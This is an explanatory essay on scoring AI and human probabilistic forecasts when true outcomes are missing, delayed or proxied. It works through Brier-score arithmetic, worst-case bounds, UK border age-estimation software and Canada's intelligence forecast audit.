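# Evaluating AI decision support when outcomes are never reliably observed

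## What calibration measures and how outcomes go missing

AI decision support is any AI system that gives a person a judgment, a probability or a recommendation, which the person may or may not follow. Doctors, judges, police officers, intelligence analysts and armed forces all use such systems. An evaluator would normally check the advice against the outcome, meaning the fact that shows whether a judgment was right. In much of this work, the outcome is never known, becomes known only decades later, or is reported to the evaluator by someone with a stake in it.

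Some young people arrive at the British border without documents, ask for asylum and claim to be under 18. If officers doubt the claim, they must decide on the spot whether to treat the person as a child or an adult. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, is testing software that estimates age from a photograph of the face, and plans to give officers the estimates from 2027. According to its public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), the decision will always stay with the officer. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that anyone whom officers class as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as the presence of a responsible adult at the asylum interview. For many young people who arrive without documents, nobody will ever learn their true age. The Home Office accepts that without official documents there is no way to determine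 age precisely, whether by eye, X-ray or software.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures the accuracy of age-estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On visa photographs, the best average error has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1, and around the ages of 16 to 18 the top systems are still off by about 2.5 years. These errors are measured against known ages. The officer's cases are people whose age no document settles, many of whom have just arrived by small boat, and nobody can confirm that the error is the same for them without knowing how old they are. There is some reason to doubt that it is. Jha reports that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed a leaked Home Office evaluation and found that the system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when the images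 had the lower quality typical of borders.

The UK uses a second, slower age assessment in place of the true outcome, and this assessment relies more on qualified social workers. Bolt (2025), in *Inspection report published*, his statement as Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, called the process more careful and thorough, "though still not guaranteed to get it right". The second assessment is a reference standard, meaning a test, panel or record that an evaluator uses in place of the true outcome. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) defines a medical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. It reserves the term "gold standard" for an error-free method, which age assessment lacks.

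### Scoring a probability

The basic measures are easiest to understand when all the outcomes are known. Suppose the border software estimated the probability that each person was under 18, and birth certificates later turned up for ten arrivals.

| Stated probability of being a child | People | Children among them | Share who were children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% |

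The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Each of the four children at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The one adult at 90% adds 0.81, and each of the five adults at 10% adds 0.01. The total is 0.90, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.09. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

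The squaring has a purpose. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected Brier score is then

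(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. This is no longer true if the score uses the absolute gap instead of the squared one. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating gives a lower, better score.

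Simple accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, counts a forecast of 51% the same as a forecast of 99%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore classes it as proper but not strictly proper. If two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, a strictly proper score gives the one with more information the better expected score. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out this result for forecasts of when an event will happen.

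The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing a score therefore means deciding, to some extent, which mistakes matter.

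### Calibration and discrimination

A single Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull them apart:

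Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives the formula for each part, and the ten arrivals are enough to work through the formulas.

Outcome variance is the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happened) times one minus the base rate. Four of the ten were children, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends only on the cases and is largest when events and non-events are equally common. To measure discrimination, the evaluator groups forecasts with the same stated probability and averages, over all forecasts, the squared distance between each group's actual frequency and the base rate. The actual frequencies were 80% in one group and 0% in the other, each 0.4 away from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.16. Calibration error is the squared distance between each group's stated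 probability and its actual frequency, averaged the same way. The stated probabilities were 90% and 10%, each 0.1 too high, so calibration error is 0.01. The score is outcome variance minus discrimination plus calibration error, or 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.09, as before. For the 1,514 intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored, the same calculation gives 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

A system that gave 40% for everybody would be better calibrated than the software. Its calibration error would be zero, because exactly 40% of the ten were children. But its discrimination would also be zero, its Brier score would be 0.24, and it would be no use to an officer, who would get the same number for a boy of twelve and a man of forty. A claim that a system is "well calibrated" therefore means little by itself. Because the best constant forecast is already calibrated, *A User-Focused Approach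 to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses it as the zero point for measuring discrimination.

A system can also fail in the opposite way. If it gave 60% to every child and 55% to every adult, it would separate the two groups perfectly but still score 0.2455, slightly worse than the lazy rival, because its numbers are so far from the frequencies. An evaluator could easily repair this by reading 60% as "child" and 55% as "adult", but would need the outcomes to discover that the relabelling was right. Missing outcomes therefore prevent an evaluator from correcting a forecaster as well as scoring it.

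Ten cases are far too few to judge calibration. If four out of a group of five were children, the true rate could be 90%, or 60%. Measuring calibration takes more data than computing an overall score, because each level of probability needs enough cases of its own. Most software can produce any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two forecasts match and the evaluator has to sort them into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one method's rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got drastically different pictures of its calibration. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, assuming only that higher forecasts should not go with lower frequencies. They also note that Murphy's formula is exact only when forecasts take a limited set of values, as in the example above.

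### Advice, decision and the two together

All of these scores measure the quality of the AI's advice. An officer still has to decide how to act on it, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. British policy strongly favours treating people as children when their age is in doubt. Officers may treat someone as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". If officers set the threshold at a 50% probability of being a child, they would make one mistake among the ten arrivals, placing an adult with children. At a 5% threshold, they would treat all ten as children and place six adults with children. The advice has a Brier score of 0.09 in both cases. Choosing between the thresholds requires weighing the harm of each mistake, which calibration figures don't measure.

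A sound decision can also turn out badly. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes an insurance claim that looks routine on all the evidence and then deteriorates in a way no reasonable procedure could have anticipated. Such luck evens out over thousands of decisions, but it may not over the handful that one officer or one general makes.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses separate variables for the algorithm's prediction, the human's decision and the joint decision that results from the two. The joint decision can be better than either part, because the person often has information the model lacks, such as what a social worker heard on a phone call or what a doctor saw in this morning's test. It can also be no better than the person's decision alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and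 colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial that randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions of programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so even good advice could hardly improve their decisions. To measure the value of combining human and AI, an evaluator has to know what people would have decided without the AI, which an accuracy test of the AI cannot show.

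### Six ways to lose an outcome

Outcomes go missing for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what an evaluator can do about it.

- The question is too vague to settle. Nobody can say for sure whether "relations will remain tense" came true, and about a fifth of the numeric forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes, typically for want of a crisp definition.
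- The answer comes only after many years. A forecast made today about the world's population in 2060 gets its first score in 2060.
- The decision hides the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it; statisticians call the lopsided records that result selective labels.
- A proxy takes the outcome's place. A hospital's accounts show what a patient's care cost, and the analyst uses the cost as a measure of how ill the patient was.
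- The advice changes the outcome. A model predicts that a pupil will fail, the school pays for a tutor, and the pupil passes.
- The party under judgment records the outcome. The National Age Assessment Board, which carries out some of the later age assessments in the UK, sits within the same Home Office whose officers made the first decision.

Several of these problems can occur at once. In the border case, the reference standard is fallible, part of the record comes from the department under scrutiny, and a decision to treat someone as a child leads to a fuller assessment, while a decision to treat them as an adult may not. Outcomes can also be available but unused. Bolt found "a surprising lack of curiosity" in the Home Office about decisions that later assessments had overturned. The prevailing view was that the two processes were too different for staff to learn anything from the later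 assessments.

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the decision cannot affect the fact in question from tasks in which it helps determine that fact. An officer's ruling on a person's age does not change the age, so a birth certificate found ten years later would still settle the matter. But when a bank refuses a loan, there will never be a repayment record, and any claim about what would have happened has to rest on assumptions about similar applicants. Waiting longer or keeping better archives can therefore help only with the first kind of task.

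Proxies are risky because they make the data look complete. Liu and colleagues retell the best-known example, an algorithm that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It seemed well calibrated for both Black and white patients when checked against the cost of care. But Black patients typically cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers used more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities in the predictions, which were calibrated to cost rather than health. One way to check a proxy, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, is to imagine a model that predicts it perfectly and ask what worries remain. Those worries are problems with the proxy itself, and predicting it more accurately won't fix them.

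Even proper scores can fail to favor honest forecasts when advice changes the outcome. Suppose an honest forecast would lead the decision-maker to an action whose two possible results are about equally likely, while a false one would lead to an action whose result is nearly certain. The scorer sees only the result of the chosen action, so the false forecast may earn the better score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that an ordinary scoring rule stops being proper under such conditions.

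### Worst-case bounds

When some outcomes are missing, an evaluator can still bound a score without guessing them. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest values the score could take across all possible values of the missing outcomes. For the Brier score, the evaluator finds the lower bound by filling each gap with the outcome that best matches the forecast, and the upper bound by filling each gap with the outcome that matches it worst.

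In a variant of the ten-arrivals example, birth certificates turn up for only seven people. The other three all had a stated 10% probability of being a child; officers treated them as adults and nobody followed them up. The scores for the seven known cases add up to 0.87, an average of 0.124. Each of the other three adds 0.01 to the total if an adult and 0.81 if a child. The table gives the full score for every possibility, next to the score of the rival that always answers 40%.

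| Children among the three missing | Software | Always 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With three of the ten outcomes missing, the software's score could be between 0.09, which is good, and 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. We therefore can't tell whether the system works. In the worst case, three of the five people it gave a 10% chance of being children were in fact children, and the calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.13.

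A missing case with stated probability p adds either p² or (1 − p)² to the total Brier score, so it widens the range of possible totals by |1 − 2p|. A missing outcome therefore adds nothing to the width if the forecast was 50%, but adds 0.8 before averaging if the forecast was 10% or 90%. This makes the bounds widest for confident systems, which are the ones an institution would most like to check.

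Comparisons are more reliable than the ranges suggest. The software's range (0.09 to 0.33) overlaps with the rival's (0.24 to 0.30), but the same three people are missing for both. Row by row, the software does better than the rival unless all three were children. An evaluator who can rule out that possibility can rank the two, though their scores remain uncertain.

Another way to handle missing outcomes is to fill them in with a middle value, but this makes the score look better than it should. Mandel and Barnes coded outcomes they could not determine as 0.5 in one of their robustness checks. Doing the same for the three missing arrivals gives the software a score of 0.135. If each of the three had an even chance of being a child, the expected score would be 0.21. A forecast can differ from a real outcome by as much as 1, but from 0.5 by at most 0.5, and squaring the errors magnifies the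 difference.

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to act on, and narrowing them requires an assumption that someone must justify. For example, assuming that at most one of the three unknown cases was a child shrinks the range to 0.09–0.17. The bounds are also valid only if the recorded outcomes are correct. If those outcomes came from a fallible reference standard instead of birth certificates, the seven "known" cases would need their own margin of error.

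Evaluators usually skip the bounds and report the score on the cases that have outcomes. In the example that score is 0.124, which makes the software look worse than it is if all three missing people were adults, and better than it is if even one was a child. More cases of the same kind would not fix this, because the error comes from how cases enter the record.

Border officers have so far judged age without any software, and estimates of how often the people they judge to be adults are actually children differ widely. Jha cites an inspection of 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76%) were children. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, 17% of the people whom officers first judged to be adults between July and December 2025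 were later found to be children. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from which people are counted. The 76% covers only people whose cases went to a second assessment. Those are likely to be the doubtful cases, so the figure should overstate the error rate among everyone judged adult. The 17% is a share of everyone judged adult, including people who were never reassessed. Any children among them are counted as correct decisions, so if the later assessments are right, the true error rate is at least 17%.

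Banks also have incomplete outcome data, because they see repayment only from applicants they approved. Liu and colleagues report that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents both accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A lender that approves only the safest people will record few defaults, and its records will contain little evidence about how the algorithm would perform on the applicants the lender rejected.

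## Canada's scoring of its intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies usually don't know how often their forecasts come true. Analysts word many forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge whether they came true, and few agencies go back to check the rest. One Canadian government unit checked forecasts it made between 2005 and 2011. Its forecasters were people, but an evaluator would score an AI system's forecasts the same way and would have to leave out the same kinds of cases.

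The forecasts came from the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which assesses foreign developments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. The division's director, Alan Barnes, adopted the CIA veteran Sherman Kent's idea that analysts should use words of probability with fixed meanings. He gave his analysts a list of terms with a number for each, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, to remind analysts what the words meant. Barnes had also begun to track how the forecast events turned out. When he met David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, Mandel pointed out that Barnes already had what he needed for an accuracy study and offered to do the statistics. Mandel gave this account in the magazine Policy Options in 2014.

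*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts found it hard to calculate a numerical probability for events they knew so little about, and worried that a number would mislead readers.

### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514

Mandel and Barnes started with every judgment in the division's reports and ended up scoring 39% of them.

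| Stage | Judgments left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | Explanations (25.3% of all judgments) and conditional forecasts (15.0%) |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | 372 with terms such as "could" or "might", too imprecise for a number |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 381 with an ambiguous outcome |
| Scored forecasts | 1,514 | 30 by teams of analysts and 18 with incomplete data |

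The first step removes the most judgments. A quarter of all the judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. Archival evidence might one day settle a few of these, but they can't be scored against later events, so even a perfect record of what happened next would leave a large part of the analysts' work unmeasured. A conditional forecast ("if X happens, Y is likely") can be scored only if X happens.

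Analysts first decided which judgments were unconditional forecasts, and their manager had the final say. The analysts therefore helped choose which of their own judgments were scored. But they gave numbers only to unconditional forecasts, so they made the choice while drafting, before anyone knew the outcomes.

Two subject-matter experts from outside the division served as outcome raters, deciding afterwards whether each predicted event had happened. They rated separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both rated, and they agreed on 90% of those. Because 50 is a small sample, the agreement rate across all the forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Random mistakes by raters would make good forecasters look worse, since reversing the outcome of a correct 90% forecast raises its Brier score from 0.01 to 0.81. Mistakes biased towards the forecast would make forecasters look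 better. The agreement rate doesn't show which kind of mistake occurred, because two raters with the same bias will agree.

### What the scores showed

The analysts could choose from only nine probabilities, from 0% to 100%, so Murphy's decomposition is exact. Discrimination reduced the outcome variance of 0.240 by 0.182, or 76%, and calibration error added 0.016, giving a mean Brier score of 0.074. The square root of 0.016 is about 0.127, so stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

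Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Given one random event of each kind, senior analysts had a 95% chance of having assigned the higher probability to the one that happened, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The average shortfall in confidence was 7.6 points. It was larger for forecasts experts rated as harder (a median of 10.6 points, against 4.4 for easier ones) and for those rated as more important to policy (7.1 against 4.4). People are usually overconfident on hard questions, but Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to managers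 and sceptical officials grow more cautious when the question is difficult or the stakes are high.

Part of the pattern may reflect a limit on how underconfident a forecast can be. A 90% forecast can be underconfident by at most 10 points, and a 75% forecast by at most 25. If the experts tended to rate a question as hard when the analyst had hedged, the "harder" group would have had more room for underconfidence.

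### Whether the exclusions mattered

Mandel and Barnes tested whether excluding so many forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They first restored the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, counting a "partial nonoccurrence" as 0.25, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a "partial occurrence" as 0.75, and the mean score rose to 0.090. They then restored the forecasts without numbers, treating each as a 50% forecast, and the mean score was 0.097. Since both scores are still very good, they concluded that the selection of cases had not biased the results.

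The second test deals with missing forecasts, which are easier to handle than missing outcomes because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Adding these 372 forecasts to the 1,514 scored ones would give an average score of about 0.109. The published figure is lower, probably because some of the 372 also had unclear outcomes and received middle values, against which a 50% forecast scores close to 0.

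The first test is too lenient because middle values make the score look better than it should, as they did for the missing border arrivals. If "partial occurrence" means that a stricter rater, forced to choose, would have a 75% chance of answering yes, then the expected score of a forecast p is (p − 0.75)² + 0.75 × 0.25, by the same formula that shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. Scoring against 0.75 keeps the first term and drops the second. The dropped term is 0.19 for partial outcomes and 0.25 for unknown ones. Restoring it for the 381 ambiguous forecasts raises the overall score from 0.090 to between 0.13 and 0.14.

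This correction assumes that each forecast has a yes-or-no answer. Some forecasts may have been so vague that events only partly matched them, and a middle value would then describe the outcome fairly. A policy-maker acting on such a forecast would still have had to settle on one reading of it.

A cruder test bounds the average score without assuming anything about the ambiguous outcomes or the probabilities that analysts gave. The 1,514 scored forecasts add up to about 112 points (1,514 × 0.074). If analysts were certain and right on all 381 ambiguous forecasts, those forecasts add nothing, and the average over all 1,895 is 0.06. If analysts were certain and wrong on all of them, they add 381 points, and the average is 0.26.

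| Assumption about the 381 ambiguous forecasts | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|
| All certain and right | 0.06 |
| Middle values, as in the published check | 0.090 |
| Middle values read as probabilities | 0.13–0.14 |
| All at 10% or 90%, and all wrong | 0.22 |
| All certain and wrong | 0.26 |
| *For comparison: always answering 50%* | *0.25* |

On the crudest bound, the analysts might have done slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, but this is very unlikely. To raise the overall score to 0.25, the ambiguous forecasts would need to average 0.95, and a wrong forecast at 90% scores only 0.81. Even if all 381 were wrong, almost three-quarters of them would have to have been stated with complete certainty. It is safe to conclude that the analysts beat the 50% rule on the forecasts to which they gave numbers. The margin is much less certain, since a score of 0.14 is almost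 twice 0.074. The stated probabilities of the ambiguous forecasts would allow a tighter bound, but the public dataset from Mandel and Barnes covers only the 1,514 scored forecasts.

The finding of underconfidence is easier to overturn than the analysts' advantage over the 50% rule, because it depends more on excluding the ambiguous forecasts. The average shortfall of 7.6 points across 1,514 forecasts would disappear if the 381 ambiguous ones were overconfident by about 30 points, for example if analysts gave them 90% and they came true 60% of the time. The published check gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Including the ambiguous forecasts, scored against middle values, raised the mean score from 0.074 to 0.090, so they must have averaged about 0.15. That corresponds to a typical gap of almost 40 points between forecast and assigned outcome, similar to the gap between a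 90% forecast and an outcome coded as 0.5. A mixture of small and very large gaps could produce the same average with less overconfidence, so the underconfidence may well be real.

### Making the forecasts bolder

If a forecaster is reliably too timid, an evaluator can correct the numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

The adjustment raises the odds of each forecast to the power a. When a is 1 nothing changes, and larger values move forecasts away from 50%. Of the values tried between 1 and 3, 2.2 gave the smallest calibration error. With that value, a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 92% (about 11 to 1).

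The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same groups and the same order, so discrimination stays at 0.182, and the Brier score falls from 0.074 to about 0.060. Because the division's scale did not include 92%, Mandel and Barnes also tried moving each adjusted forecast to the nearest value analysts could use. Forecasts of 60% became 75%, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, with matching changes below 50%. The typical gap was then 4.6 points.

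The researchers warned that a correction can fit the quirks of one set of forecasts, especially a small set, and do worse on the next. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on the 1,514 forecasts and measured the gain on those same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They also warned that officials who have learned that a unit is too cautious may already be adjusting its forecasts in their heads. Unless someone tells these officials about the change, they will adjust forecasts that have already been corrected.

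Mandel and Barnes also advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 national security officials, most of them military officers from NATO members and partner countries, to estimate the chances that various statements were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Those answers have an average Brier score of about 0.35, and the Canadian correction would worsen it to 0.43 by moving them to 100%.

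The simplified correction also turns "almost certain" into "certain", a drawback that the Brier score only partly reflects. A single failure among those forecasts would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, and a minister who heard "certain" might stop preparing for the alternative.

### How hard the questions were

A score of 0.074 is impressive only if the questions were difficult, and Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published alongside the Canadian study, doubted that anyone could tell whether they were. Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that the best political experts explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. But his experts did worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead, while 59% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96%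 less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning that the analyst gave at least 90% to what happened. Tetlock and Mellers's best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadians' in a forecasting tournament with similar time frames, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

Experts sorted the Canadian questions into easier and harder ones after the outcomes were known, and events tend to look more predictable in hindsight. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by some date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, even though one nervous junior officer could have started one. They also object that the Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, so an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict a world war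 would have an excellent score.

The wording of the forecasts may also have inflated the 76% figure. The Canadian outcomes included negative statements ("President X will not be elected") as well as positive ones. If an analyst gives a 10% chance of war in each of 100 places and no war occurs, outcome variance and discrimination are both zero, and the Brier score is 0.01. If half of those forecasts are instead worded as "there will be no war", at 90%, the Brier score is still 0.01, but outcome variance and discrimination both rise to 0.25. The analyst then appears to explain 100% of the variance by predicting that nothing will change. Explained variance therefore can't be safely compared between studies unless their questions are worded similarly. A better test would compare the analysts' scores with those of a forecaster who always predicts no change, or with those of informed outsiders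 answering the same questions.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, answered part of this criticism with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. Forecasts that analysts made with near certainty (5% or less, or 95% or more) showed worse discrimination than the rest, but they should have shown the best if easy questions explained the good results. The key judgments, which intelligence reports highlight for senior readers, were as accurate as the forecasts in general. This is decent evidence that the skill did not come only from questions the analysts found easy. But the study still compared the forecasts with various kinds of guesswork, which is a weak baseline when most things stay the same from one month to the next.

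The larger study also lost more cases. It could translate the wording of 2,013 forecasts into probabilities, but the other 1,609, or 44% of the total, were too vague. Even with all of the vague forecasts counted as 50%, the full set did much better than guessing, though its accuracy could still be much worse than that of the codable forecasts alone. If the codable forecasts scored 0.074, as in the first study, the full set would average about 0.15, and nearly three-quarters of that total would come from the vague forecasts. Counting vague forecasts as 50% gives analysts a reason to write clearly, because they can protect their scores by being vague if such forecasts are excluded.

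### What readers received, and who keeps score

All of these scores use the division's own numbers, which never appeared in the finished reports. Officials saw phrases such as "very unlikely" and had to interpret them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and added new analyses of its data. They found that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not analysts had assigned numbers, and that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. The 0.074 therefore describes the forecasts as the analysts meant them, and the advice officials took from the reports was probably less accurate. Mandel and Irwin recommend putting the numbers in the reports.

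They also recommend that agencies track their accuracy routinely, which most did not do in 2021. Friedman found in 2025 that most national security bureaucracies still did not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct errors of judgment. American agencies have traditionally resisted tracking accuracy, arguing that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism. They grade reports on tradecraft instead. The labor involved is another obstacle, since someone has to go through years of old reports and establish what happened.

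Friedman offers a quicker exercise. Most of his questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so he could score the answers at once. Giving a whole class individual feedback took about twenty minutes. He also had a randomly chosen group of participants spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

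A quiz of this kind avoids the problem of missing outcomes because its questions have known answers. But it measures one person's quick intuition, whereas a Canadian forecast had passed through a manager and often several colleagues before it was recorded. That difference may be why one study found severe overconfidence and the other found underconfidence. It also means that an agency can't learn how good its reports are by testing its staff. Participants in every class, at military colleges in several countries, told Friedman that they had never received such feedback before or considered that anyone could collect it.

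## American intelligence estimates that give no numbers

The Canadian analysts recorded numbers for most of their forecasts, even though officials never saw the numbers. An evaluator of American intelligence usually has only the published words. The most authoritative American reports, National Intelligence Estimates, give the combined judgment of the intelligence agencies and express likelihood in words. In a January 2007 estimate on Iraq's stability, the agencies judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" there. To score that judgment, an evaluator has to decide what probability "not likely" conveys and how much outside involvement would count as a "major driver".

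### Sherman Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility" that year. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the same sentence would get a Brier score of 0.04 on the lowest reading and 0.64 on the highest.

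Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five phrases to odds.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and barred modifying it with words such as "serious". Many colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. The opponents Kent called "poets" thought prose about uncertain matters could convey only a general impression, and pointed out that many readers were poets too. Foster soon left, and Kent gave up on an official vocabulary.

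Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms. Even the meaning of "probable" shifted. When Abbot Smith, who worked on the estimates with Kent, summarised Kent's rules five years later, he put the word at 60 or 65%, the bottom of Kent's range. The agencies eventually adopted a scale. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reproduces a seven-term version from a 2007 estimate on Iran. Such a scale helps readers interpret "likely", but not a term like "major driver".

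Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Kent as saying that the accuracy of the estimates was "almost impossible" to establish. Smith reports in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he once tried to count the right and wrong judgments and had to give up.

### Scoring what readers understood

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) proposed scoring such documents on the probabilities that readers infer from them. The "major driver" judgment illustrates the method.

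1. **Extract the events.** An evaluator lists every event that the document forecasts without conditions, keeps close to the original wording, and adds a time period if the document has none. The Iraq sentence became the event that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence between January 2007 and July 2009.
2. **Infer the probabilities.** Several people read the whole document and write down the probability it conveys for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Two readers gave 80% and 85%, and a third declined to answer. The average was 83%.
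3. **Establish the outcome.** Outcome raters who have seen neither the document nor the readers' numbers research what happened. They answer on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle. One rater judged the event false, and the other could not tell.
4. **Score.** A single rater's answer is enough if no other rater contradicts it, so this event counted as not having happened. The absolute error, the gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.83.

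Three more events from the same estimate show how differently the steps can turn out.

| Event | Readers' probabilities | Did it happen? | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85% | No; don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 80%, 85% | Yes; don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria shelters exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | Yes; yes | 0.15 |
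| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | Yes; no | Not scored |

The violence and stability events come from the same sentence, yet one counted as a bad miss and the other as a success, each based on a single rater's judgment. Raters were openly exasperated by such wording. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), an earlier account of the work, gives a sample response: "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?"

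In the Turkish case, the raters contradicted each other, so the event dropped out. The readers had disagreed too, probably because the agencies had never made the forecast. The agencies had written that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" the safe haven, and the extraction step turned this judgment about Turkey's intentions into a forecast of success. If careful readers take 30% and 70% from the same text, the text did not convey a definite probability.

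Hiding the forecast from the people who rate outcomes matters most when the outcome is unclear. A rater who knows that the agencies expected an event may look harder for signs of it or give the agencies the benefit of the doubt. The blinding is incomplete, though, because the events keep the document's wording. A rater deciding whether outside actors were "not a major driver" can guess which way the agencies leaned.

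The method needs nothing from a document's authors except the text, so an evaluator could also apply it to assessments written by an AI system that states no probabilities.

### What fourteen documents showed

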